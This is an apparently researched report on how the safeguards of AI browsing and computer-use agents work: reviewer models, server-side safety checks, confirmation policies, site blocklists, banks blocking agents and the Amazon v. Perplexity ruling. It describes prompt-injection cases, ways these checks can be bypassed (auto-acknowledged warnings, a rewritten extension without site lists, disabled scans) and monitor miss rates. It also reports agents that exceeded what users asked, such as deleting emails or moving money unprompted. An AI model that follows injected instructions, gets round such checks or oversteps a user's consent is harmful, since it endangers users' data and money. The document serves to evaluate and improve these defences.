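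In Anthropic's tests, this process blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer might ask Claude to "clean up" proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite their history. In a browser, the reviewer might take a request to tidy an inbox as permission to delete hundreds of emails.

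In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic check did far better than people, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands they had seen. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding their review would have helped very little. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to important systems, presumably expecting them to be more careful than the average tester.

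Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who do the riskiest work may prefer to approve each step. The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged.

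An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in automatic mode, but the mode's check made little difference, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models without it. Automated review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a larger effect, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The study is not a neutral comparison between the two companies, because Anthropic commissioned it and the attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model.

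It's unclear how well the Claude Code results apply to the Chrome extension. Anthropic says the extension's automatic check can see the latest screenshot. This helps it work out what a button does, which it couldn't tell from the click's coordinates alone. But the screenshot also exposes the check to whatever an attacker has written on the page, which the Claude Code design was meant to avoid.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

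Google does not show web pages to Chrome's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic. Suppose a review on the shoe shop's website contains a hidden instruction to send the user's home address to another site. The main model reads the review and may follow the instruction. The critic receives only the proposal to send the address to a site that has nothing to do with buying shoes, and should reject it.

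If the critic rejects an action, it sends the reason to the main model, which tries to make a better plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control to the user. Parker argues that the critic can work with little context because its task is simpler than the main model's. But having little context also limits the mistakes it can detect. It would probably approve an order for shoes in the wrong size, because the user wanted to order shoes.

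Parker gives no miss rate for the critic, so we can't compare it with Claude's automatic check. Claude's check replaces most of the questions the user would otherwise have to answer, whereas Chrome's agent is still supposed to involve the user in payments, messages and other sensitive actions after the critic has approved them. This takes more of the user's time but gives them a chance to catch mistakes such as the wrong shoe size.

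### What remains when Claude skips approvals

Anthropic's permissions guide seems to contradict itself about whether Claude asks for permission in "Skip all approvals" mode. It describes the mode as one in which Claude "doesn't pause to ask" and nothing automatically checks its actions. But it also lists four kinds of action that require the user's explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information into websites, and permanently deleting things.

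The list is most sensibly read as an exception to the general description. When Anthropic launched the extension in August 2025, it wrote that Claude kept "certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions" even in its autonomous mode. Anthropic's other products have similar exceptions. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a training page on Claude Cowork, states that the user must click "Allow" before Cowork permanently deletes files, even in Skip mode. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a user's rules against particular tools still apply in the mode that bypasses permission requests.

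The safety page has a similar problem. It says a classifier checks every action before it runs, but later says this screening runs in automatic mode. Together, the two pages describe Skip mode as follows.

| Protection | In "Skip all approvals" |
|---|---|
| Question before each ordinary action | Off |
| Automatic check of each action | Off |
| Scan of web pages for prompt injections | Probably on, since Anthropic doesn't tie it to a mode |
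| Sites blocked by Anthropic or an employer | Probably on; an employer's blocklist applies regardless of user permissions |
| Question before opening a financial site | Unclear |
| Permission for the four sensitive kinds of action | On, according to the guide's list |
| Ban on purchases and other prohibited actions | On, according to the guide |

The rule on financial sites is unclear because the guide says that some websites require approval for every action, but doesn't say whether this applies in Skip mode. If a user in Skip mode is signed in to a bank, Claude may not ask for approval before opening the bank's site.

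Anthropic recently added permanent deletion to the list of actions that need permission. It had previously prohibited deletion altogether, along with purchases, but the latest copy of the guide allows it if the user agrees. This makes Claude more useful for clearing out an old mailbox. However, the attack in which an email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete a user's messages would now succeed if the user clicked to approve the deletion. To prevent it, the user would have to notice that the request came from an email and not from them.

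As with the prohibited actions, Anthropic doesn't explain what enforces the four permission requirements. If they depend on Claude asking, it will probably sometimes fail to ask, as OpenAI's agents did in roughly 6% to 9% of the tested cases. In Skip mode, no second model would stop a deletion the user hadn't approved.

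## What remains when other software runs the same model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also rent their models to developers through an API, which lets the developer's software send requests to the company's servers. A developer can use the API to build a browsing agent with a different scaffold. That agent keeps the limits the company trained into the model but loses those the company wrote into its own product. Other limits run on the company's servers, and some of these work only if the developer's software supports them.

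### Who carries out a click

Suppose a small firm builds an agent called Billclerk that uses a rented model to pay customers' electricity bills. The agent runs the usual loop of screenshots and actions, but the firm supplies its own scaffold and browser. The model might return a short piece of structured text specifying a left click 405 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 157 from the top.

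Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide for developers who rent an OpenAI model from the company, explains that the developer has to supply the code that turns the model's text output into a click. Anthropic divides the work the same way. Its *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions that Claude can request, including clicking, typing and zooming in, and the developer's application carries out all of them.

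If the model proposes to open Northbank's website, Billclerk's code decides whether to open it. Anthropic's site list has no effect, because Claude's Chrome extension checks that list before opening each site and Billclerk has no such step. Unless the firm writes its own list, its agent can open any site its browser can reach. OpenAI advises developers to keep an allowlist of domains and actions and to block everything else.

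Sometimes another company runs the browser. OpenAI names Browserbase and three other partners that rent out browsers or desktops, and advises developers to use the partner's network rules to restrict which sites a session can reach. Developers can also use a browser that OpenAI hosts. The company running the browser may then enforce the site list, but the developer usually still has to write it.

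### Limits in the model, on the server and in the product

| Where the limit is | Examples | What a new scaffold gets |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Trained refusals, the habit of asking before risky steps, resistance to prompt injection | All of them, as tendencies that can fail |
| On the provider's servers | Scans of screenshots, checks of proposed actions, usage policies, account suspensions | Most of them, though some are optional or need the scaffold's cooperation |
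| In the product | Site lists, watch mode, permission screens, logged-out mode | None, unless the developer builds them |

Other trained behaviors remain with the model along with its refusals. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to undo its own changes during long tasks without disturbing the user's work. An agent built on that model should behave this way even if its developer has never thought about the problem.

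It is less clear which system prompt instructions remain. When a developer uses Anthropic's computer use tool, the API adds a system prompt that begins by describing the functions Claude can call. Anthropic doesn't publish the whole prompt, so it may also contain safety rules. But any rule that exists only in the Chrome extension's own prompt would be missing from Billclerk.

A product can add a lot of protection for passwords. ChatGPT's cloud browser and 1Password for Claude both keep the user's password away from the model. Anthropic advises API developers to put the username and password in the prompt if Claude needs to log in, but warns that signed-in access makes a prompt injection more dangerous. A Billclerk customer's password might therefore be part of the model's input, unless the firm builds a separate sign-in form itself.

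The provider can also refuse to give a developer access to a model. Microsoft required developers to register for OpenAI's older computer-use model and granted access according to its own criteria. Once developers have access, a provider can suspend those who break its rules, if it finds out. Anthropic says the screenshots and keystrokes from a session are stored in the developer's environment. It also allows computer use under zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep a customer's API data. Classifiers can still scan each request as it arrives, but Anthropic would presumably have less data for spotting abuse that spans many sessions.

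### OpenAI's safety checks

OpenAI's servers can warn the developer's software that something may be wrong. Microsoft described three checks in December 2025.

| Check | What it examines | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | The screenshot, for text that might change the model's behaviour | Ask the user to review the action |
| Irrelevant domain | The page's address, compared with the conversation | Ask the user to review the action |
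| Sensitive domain | The page's address | Make sure that a user is actively watching |

Suppose Billclerk has opened Northbank's website. The server flags the domain as sensitive, and its next reply contains a proposed click and a warning. Billclerk is supposed to involve the customer before clicking. Its next request must then acknowledge the warning for the task to continue.

So other scaffolds do get some kind of sensitive-site list, but it only produces a warning. Microsoft leaves watch mode to the developer and suggests measuring whether the user is engaged with the application. Measuring engagement well is hard, as Willison's test of Atlas showed, and a small firm may do it worse than OpenAI.

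The checks rely on the developer in other ways too. The server receives the page's address only if the application sends it, and the screenshots in Microsoft's sample program leave out the address bar. The warning arrives with the proposed click, and the acknowledgment goes back with the screenshot taken after the click. The server can therefore refuse to continue the task, but it can't stop the scaffold from making that click. The acknowledgment also doesn't prove that a person read the warning, since it contains little more than the warning's identifier.

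Microsoft's description covers the older preview model, and OpenAI may have changed the categories since. OpenAI's current developer guide still refers to pending safety checks, so the mechanism still exists.

### What the sample programs do with a warning

Developers often start from a sample program, so the way it handles warnings can end up in real products. Steel, which rents out remote browsers for agents, publishes starter programs in four programming languages. According to Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, all four acknowledge OpenAI's safety checks automatically by default. Steel describes this default as suitable for a demonstration and tells developers to show each warning to a person before using the program in production.

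A firm that overlooked this advice could sell an agent that receives a warning at a bank's website and carries on. Its customers would have trouble noticing, because an agent that answers warnings itself looks the same to them as one that receives none.

OpenAI's current samples are much stricter. In one, the model looks up a parcel's pickup details, and any pending safety check ends the run. OpenAI tells developers to add human approval only when their application can handle it. Microsoft's older sample prompts the user to confirm and stops unless the user says yes.

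The parcel sample also checks that a click falls on the one permitted control, both when approving the click and just before making it, because the page may have changed in between. In another sample, the model fills in a visitor badge, and the scaffold allows it only to type "Mira" into one field and click one button. A prompt injection could cause the model to try typing something else, but the scaffold would reject that input.

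OpenAI also has a feature called Decisions for applications where every permitted action is known in advance. The model only picks an action from a list, such as sending a customer's message to the billing team, to the technical team or to a person for review. This is about as strict as a limit can be, but it wouldn't suit an agent that has to navigate an unfamiliar website.

### Confirmation policies since GPT-5.4

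GPT-5.4's switch to a written confirmation policy, described earlier, matters most to developers. Before March 2026, developers who used OpenAI's computer-use models got the policy that OpenAI had trained into the models, even if it didn't suit their product. Now they can add their own policy to the one OpenAI supplies for high-risk actions.

For Billclerk, the developer might write that the agent may submit a meter reading without asking but must ask before changing the customer's tariff. OpenAI could also let users set their own policies, for example to make the model ask more often, but it didn't offer this when it released GPT-5.4.

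The change makes confirmations harder to classify. GPT-5.4 has learned how to follow a confirmation policy, but the text of OpenAI's policy comes from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI supplies this text through the API as well as in ChatGPT, so it should reach Billclerk too. However, a model trained to follow written policies will presumably also follow a careless one, as long as it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's.

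What a developer can't change is less clear. OpenAI bases the arrangement on its instruction hierarchy, in which the company's system message takes precedence over the developer's instructions, and the developer's over the user's. OpenAI's rules on high-risk actions should therefore override anything Billclerk's developer writes. But OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 doesn't list those actions.

OpenAI presents the list of risky actions in its current guide as rules for developers to apply in their own application and execution environment. It doesn't identify which rules the model will still follow if the developer's policy is looser. Financial transactions are an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's agents have always had to confirm purchases.

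OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* offers a sample instruction that developers may add to their own prompts. It says that "safety, honesty, privacy, and permission constraints do not yield" when the user changes their mind about something else. This limits what users can change, but not what developers can.

The same page has a sample policy on when to ask. The model should go ahead if the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk. It should ask before a step that is irreversible or has outside effects, such as a purchase or a message, and when it needs the user to provide sensitive information or make an important choice. This policy is much vaguer than the list in the computer-use guide. For example, the guide has the agent confirm before it unsubscribes from notifications, but a model following the sample policy might consider that step reversible and low-risk.

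Even when a model produces a question at the right moment, the scaffold still has to show it to the customer, wait for an answer and act on it. OpenAI tells developers that "the model's request to act is not user permission". It also advises them not to rely on written instructions alone. This is consistent with its early tests of Operator, in which such instructions prevented only some prompt injections.

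### Several actions at once

Checking each action is fairly simple if the model proposes one click at a time, but newer models often propose several at once. Claude can return a batch of actions, such as typing an amount, clicking "Continue" and clicking "Pay". If Billclerk asked the customer only after running the whole batch, the payment would already have gone through. Anthropic therefore advises developers who use confirmations to check before each action, and OpenAI tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs approval.

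OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write a program that operates the browser. One program can contain loops and conditions and perform dozens of clicks, so the scaffold can't easily detect from the code which clicks will make a payment. OpenAI advises enforcing permissions inside the functions that the program calls. Billclerk could give the model one function for reading bills and another for paying them, and make the payment function require the customer's approval every time.

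OpenAI's own demonstration prints each program and asks the user to approve it. OpenAI calls this conservative, but it would be poor protection for most customers, because few of them can read Python.

The three safety checks might not cover these programs. According to Microsoft, warnings are attached to requests from OpenAI's computer tool, whereas a program arrives as an ordinary function call. OpenAI may scan such calls another way, but its advice puts the responsibility on the developer's software.

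Function calls may also be a weak point for the model itself. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on known prompt injections and found that it had become better at resisting those sent through email connections but slightly worse at resisting those sent through function calls. A developer's own browsing tools usually return page text through function calls. The test is also likely to overstate the model's resistance, because OpenAI drew the examples from the same data it used in training. The company cautions that the results don't measure resistance to new attacks.

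### Anthropic's default scan

Classifiers automatically scan the screenshots and other results that Anthropic's computer-use tool returns. If they detect a possible prompt injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn off the scan, which Anthropic says may not be ideal for some uses, such as an agent that works without a person present.

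Anthropic has changed what happens after its classifiers detect a possible attack. In September 2025, the classifiers steered the model to ask the user to confirm the next action, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's page. Now Claude may be able to decide what to do without asking, by comparing the suspicious instruction with the user's request. This interrupts the user less and suits unattended agents better, but the user may never hear about an attack, and the model under attack has to judge whether it is being attacked.

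Users of Claude's Chrome extension have more protection because Anthropic also checks proposed actions there. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check for developers who use the computer-use tool. It also ties the screenshot scan to that tool, so developers who write their own clicking functions may not get the scan either.

The developer also decides whether the agent must ask a human to confirm its actions. Anthropic tells developers to inform users of the risks of computer use and get their consent before enabling it. But users consent only once, at the start, so a Billclerk customer would get no warning that the agent was about to pay the wrong bill.

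One limit on Claude apparently applies in every scaffold. Anthropic notes that Claude's ability to create accounts and post on social media is limited, even though it can visit the sites. This suggests that Claude was trained to refuse these tasks, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate, so "limited" could mean anything from occasional reluctance to near-certain refusal.

### Google's policy categories

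Google gives the server a larger role. When Gemini proposes an action, a safety system can classify it as allowed, requiring confirmation, or blocked. The decision can depend on seven policies, which cover financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files and other data, consent banners, and legal agreements.

A request from Billclerk to press "Pay" would presumably come back requiring confirmation. The firm's software should then ask the customer and include the answer in its next message to Google. Google's sample code for this step is a placeholder that prints the warning and continues without waiting for an answer, so developers have to write the actual question. If the server blocks an action, Google says the application should stop or handle the interruption. Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, the version for its cloud customers, suggests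 giving the model different feedback or ending the session.

Developers can switch off some of the policies. Google's example is an agent that archives old log files, which would be tedious to use if it asked about every change. But in June Google added a note to its documentation, recorded in Tech Dev Notes' change log *Gemini Docs* (2026), that switching off a policy doesn't guarantee that the server will stop asking for confirmation, and that applications must still handle the server's decisions. Google thus keeps part of the decision on its own servers, much as OpenAI keeps its rules for high-risk actions.

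Google's scan for prompt injections, by contrast, is off unless the developer turns it on. When it is on, the server blocks execution if it finds hidden instructions in a screenshot. Without it, the agent depends mainly on the model's own resistance. Google claims it trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against such attacks, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that the company published no research or test results to support the claim.

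Google also offers developers a sample system prompt that is stricter than OpenAI's guide in some respects. It requires the model to ask before signing in to any account, whereas OpenAI lets the agent sign in to a site that the user has already asked it to visit. But the sample contradicts itself on CAPTCHAs, first forbidding the model to solve them under any circumstances and then telling it to ask for confirmation before doing so. Different models, or the same model at different times, could easily interpret that rule differently.

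### Defaults and terms compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default check | Warnings about hostile text and about irrelevant or sensitive sites | Scan of screenshots and other tool results for prompt injections | Classification of proposed actions |
| What follows a detection | The application must acknowledge the warning | Claude checks where the instruction came from | The application must ask the user, or stop |
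| Who sets the rules on confirmation | OpenAI for high-risk actions, the developer for others | The developer | Google, with some policies that developers can switch off |
| How a developer can loosen the limits | By writing a confirmation policy | By asking Anthropic to turn off the scan | By switching off some policies |

The entries for OpenAI combine the checks that Microsoft described for the older model with the confirmation rules introduced with GPT-5.4.

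Contracts also set limits. Anthropic's terms forbid developers from using its computer use tool to break the law or violate its Acceptable Use Policy. This covers a firm that builds an agent to commit fraud. It's less clear that it covers a firm that forgets to have its agent ask customers before paying, and Anthropic's documentation for the tool doesn't specifically ban skipping confirmations.

Google comes closer to such a ban. A June copy of its guide at Tech Dev Notes (2026) refers developers to the Gemini API's additional terms and to Google's prohibited-use policy. That policy has a clause against circumventing safety filters, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. A developer who answered Google's confirmation requests without consulting the user might violate this clause, depending on whether the requests count as safety filters.

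OpenAI's guide presents confirmation as something the application must enforce, and leaves contractual requirements to the company's general terms. But any of the three companies would have trouble enforcing a contractual ban, because the provider receives a message that the user has agreed and has no direct way of knowing whether anybody asked them. It could notice some suspicious cases, such as an agent that gets hundreds of approvals, each within a few seconds. Otherwise it would probably learn of a violation from a complaint, after the harm had occurred.

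Google also advised developers in June to avoid using the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions where serious errors can't be corrected. Bank transfers would often fit that description. But this is only advice, and the confirmation policy for financial transactions suggests Google expects developers to build agents that handle payments anyway.

### Claude without its site list

AI Productivity describes an independent rewrite of Claude's browser extension that omits Anthropic's site list. This shows that the list is part of the product, not the model, so it restrains people who use the official software but not developers who write their own.

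The rewrite still sends its requests to Claude, so it keeps whatever Anthropic has trained into the model. If a user asks for help stealing from someone else's account, Claude may refuse, as it would in the official extension. Anthropic's usage policy also still applies to the person running the rewrite. AI Productivity therefore goes too far in warning that "no restrictions" means exactly that.

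The rewrite's existence doesn't show whether Claude refuses equally often. On a blocked site, the official extension stops Claude before it has a chance to refuse. Without the list, Claude reaches the bank's transfer page, where its refusal is one of the few remaining barriers, and it might decline every transfer or almost none.

Testing Claude in other software could help show whether its ban on purchases comes from training or from the extension's prompt. If Claude declined purchases just as often in software without any of Anthropic's product instructions, training would be the likely cause. If it bought whatever the user asked for, the ban probably came from the prompt or other parts of the extension.

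### Measuring one model in different scaffolds

Several of the prompt injection tests described earlier compared the same model with and without a product's outside checks. The extension's improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 nearly sixfold, and automated review in Codex cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. Attacks can therefore succeed several times as often against the same model in one scaffold as in another.

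Billclerk's risk would probably lie between that of the model alone and that of the finished product. If the firm used Anthropic's tool, it would get the default scan but not the extension's check of each action. It might also add its own protections, such as an allowlist containing only the utility's website, which could make many attacks harmless even if they fooled the model.

These tests measured attacks by outsiders, and their results may not apply to refusals. OpenAI's figures for refused bank transfers, such as ChatGPT agent's 89%, are for the model with the prompts and tools that OpenAI chose. A developer's scaffold has a different prompt and may give the model pages as text or ask it to write a program. A model that has learned to recognize a bank transfer in a screenshot may not recognize the same transfer in a line of code.

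OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It treats the results for GPT-5.4 as a lower bound because different prompts or scaffolding could bring out behaviour that its testers didn't see. The same caution should apply to published refusal rates, which may be too high.

OpenAI has also measured how often GPT-5.4 breaks its content rules without other safeguards. It took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy. OpenAI expects the product to do better because other safeguards also check the replies. The test is useful because it separates the model from the product, but it covers chat, where a bad reply is text rather than an action.

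A similar test for agents could be fairly small. Researchers could give the same requests for bank transfers to one model in two scaffolds, using a mock bank so that no money moved. They would need about 250 requests in each scaffold to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the refusal rate from 89% to 80%.

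## Agents on bank and government sites in 2026

A website's owner can also block agents, whichever model and scaffold they use. In October 2026, several large American banks said they were blocking agents after customers had given them their banking passwords. In June 2026, an Australian government portal refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests, but the agent got in anyway.

### What each bank blocks

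Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, as Pan reports in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (2026). The next day, Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said it was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to log in for clients. Citigroup confirmed a similar rule that week.

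The table combines the terms in The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) with details from IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

| Bank | Rule for outside agents | Read-only access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password, no moving money | Balances and similar data, through services such as Plaid | Executives and a spokeswoman |
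| Charles Schwab | No unauthorized logins | Schwab is developing its own connections | Chief executive |
| Citigroup | No logging in, no transactions on its platforms | Limited, through approved providers | Company statement |
| Bank of America | Restricted access to accounts, no moving money | Balances, through authorized connections | *Financial Times* report; chief executive on human approval |
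| Morgan Stanley | No access to its platforms | Not stated | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk | Yes, through authorized connections | Published terms |

A JPMorgan customer can therefore still use a read-only connection like the one ChatGPT offers, but can't have an agent log in to the bank's website and pay a bill.

Schwab plans to offer its connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside data and tools. An agent could look up balances and investment research but not move money. IBTimes UK points out that Schwab's permissions impose this restriction, since MCP by itself doesn't make a connection read-only.

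### What unnamed sources added

On 22 October, Axios reported that banks were detecting agents inside customers' accounts. In many cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password and agreed to the access, but the bank had not agreed to it. Axios also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to act independently of their users. Reuters cited two unnamed sources of its own, who confirmed only that major banks were blocking agents.

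Some later coverage made the claims sound firmer. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* reported that agents had acted without the customers' permission. Axios's sources had made the weaker claim that the actions appeared to be independent of instructions, because a bank doesn't see what the customer asked for. In a hypothetical example from Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, a customer asks an agent to buy something with a credit card that has reached its limit, and the agent moves money from another account to cover the purchase. The customer never agreed to the transfer, but the bank would see only a transfer from a correctly signed-in account.

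Gulf News found no confirmed customer losses from the activity that Axios and Reuters described. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents that use a customer's login. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, so its block was probably a precaution.

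Only Schwab gave a figure, and it is small. Wurster put the number of blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" a week, according to IBTimes UK. The National Law Review reported this as 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, and PYMNTS reported it as dozens of blocks a week for a single agent, Meta's Muse. Wurster's quoted remarks are about agents that tried to log in and don't show how many would have moved money.

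### Muse and the customer's money

Muse, which Meta released in September 2026, is a personal agent that shops, books and sends messages for its user. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sentinel also treats reading and writing as separate permissions, which expire after a time, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

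Muse is supposed to ask before it makes a purchase. It then pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card that works only once and only for the approved purchase.

A customer who shares a bank password with Muse potentially lets it do anything the customer can do on the bank's website. Meta says Muse needs the user's agreement for actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A bank transfer presumably needs it too, but that protection depends on Sentinel recognizing the transfer and on the user reading the request. Anthropic's written rules are stricter, since Claude must ask before opening a financial site and may not make transactions there. OpenAI trained its 2025 agents to refuse bank transfers.

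At least some of the agents that banks turned away were Muse, which has limits of its own. Schwab said that it blocks Muse, and Dimon named Muse and another agent, Instinct. A customer who asks Muse to check a Schwab account and supplies the password has approved the visit, so Sentinel has little reason to stop it, and the bank's block doesn't mean that Sentinel failed. The agents that reportedly contacted call centres are harder to assess, because neither Gulf News nor IBTimes UK names the products behind them. They may have come from a well-known company or from somebody's own scaffold.

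### How a bank recognizes an agent

A bank's block runs on the bank's servers. Unlike a developer's site list, it applies equally to Muse, Claude's extension and an agent that a customer built, and the customer can't turn it off in the agent's settings. But it works only if the bank detects that the visitor is an agent.

Sites have difficulty keeping out an agent that has the customer's password. The National Law Review explains that such an agent has the same permissions as the customer and leaves no separate record of its actions. A one-time code sent to the customer's phone stops a thief who has only the password, but it does little to stop an agent, because a customer who wants the agent to get in will pass on the code.

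The bank has to rely on indirect signs to detect agents. It may be able to detect an agent such as Muse, which runs on a remote machine, because the connection comes from a data centre instead of the customer's usual laptop. An agent in the customer's own Chrome browser shares the customer's computer, cookies and internet connection, so it is probably much harder to spot. Wurster thinks Schwab blocks few agents because few people use them for their finances. He may be right, but his daily report covers only the agents that Schwab detects.

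Websites also block agents by mistake. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, yet its checks that visitors are human have interrupted Muse, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026). The property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences against data scraping sometimes block agents it permits. Some owners may block agents without having decided to, because since 15 September new websites that use the security company Cloudflare have by default blocked agents on pages with advertisements.

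Agents could solve part of this problem by identifying themselves, and Meta is developing a protocol for this called Poppy. A bank could then give a declared agent fewer permissions than its customer. However, a declared agent is much easier to block, so developers have a reason not to declare their agents to sites that don't want agents. A malicious bot would either not identify itself or pose as an agent that the bank trusts.

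### Security and liability

Some agents transfer funds by logging in with shared passwords and reading the screen, a method that JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called "not secure". The National Law Review lists several related worries, including agents that exceed a spending limit and fraudsters who use prompt injection to change a payment. Better models would reduce both risks.

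Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, which should prevent a malicious web page from getting the model to reveal one. But the passwords are still on a machine that Meta runs and the bank doesn't control. If somebody broke into that machine, customers could lose money even if Muse had never made a mistake.

The banks also want to settle who is liable for what an agent does in a customer's account. "There's a liability transfer," Dimon said of customers who let outside agents into their accounts. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's agreement will state that such a customer authorizes everything the agent does. JPMorgan blocks agents, but this term covers those that get past the block.

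Wells Fargo added a similar rule to its terms, effective 24 November 2026. The terms treat every transaction by an agent as authorized by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. If an agent sent $2,000 to the wrong person, the customer would have trouble recovering the money from Wells Fargo under these terms and might have to pursue the agent's developer instead. The terms may not settle every case, because responsibility also depends on the law and on what happened. According to the National Law Review, regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarification.

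Bank of America is working on rules with agent developers about who pays. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorize any money that leaves an account. Of the banks' positions, this is the closest to the confirmations in OpenAI's and Google's products. If the bank asked for approval in its own app, it wouldn't have to trust the agent to ask.

### Deposits and competition

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from moving money. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which software keeps moving households' cash to wherever it earns the most. Checking accounts paid about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5%. Banks fund loans partly with low-interest checking deposits, and one estimate cited by The National Law Review puts the possible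 cost to them at $47 billion a year.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone", because customers can already move their money online quickly. But many of them leave it where it is. If they stay because they don't want to compare accounts and fill in forms, an agent would remove that obstacle. If they stay because they trust their bank or hardly think about interest, Scharf is probably right.

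Several companies that block agents also offer rival tools. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, which moves idle money for its customers, and Schwab has an AI assistant called Charley. Outside banking, Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents, while its own Buy for Me feature buys products from other brands' websites.

The security argument may still be right. A bank worried only about fraud and a bank worried only about losing deposits would both stop outside agents from making transfers, so the blocks aren't evidence of which motive matters more. Moynihan's proposal would be a better test. If customers approved each transfer themselves, a misled agent would be much less dangerous, but an agent could still find a better rate and prepare the transfer. A bank that refused even this would find it harder to argue that security was its main concern.

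Fees could also limit agents' read-only access to bank accounts. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that required banks to share account data with services the customer chose and forbade them to charge for it. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau has since been reconsidering it, including the ban on fees. If banks are allowed to charge for the approved connection and they also block password logins, an agent's developer will have no free way to reach a customer's data.

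### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute about shopping has brought before the courts the question of whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use a site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and refused to identify it as an agent. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user.

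In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered users' accounts with their permission but "without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the site.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on the question, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. The court held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had.

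The court based this conclusion on where the assistant's scaffold runs. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the user's computer carries them out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

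The same reasoning might not protect Meta. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's own machines communicate directly with the sites it visits. The court expressly left open whether a company whose agent works that way, or acts with more autonomy, might itself be accessing the site. The same question applies to OpenAI's cloud browser. A Chrome extension on the user's own computer is closer to Comet.

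The ruling also doesn't oblige a website to admit agents. The court ruled only on the anti-hacking laws and left contract claims open. According to a footnote quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to the piece, asks whether this leaves users exposed to claims from Amazon. A bank customer who broke the bank's terms by sharing a password could be in a similar position.

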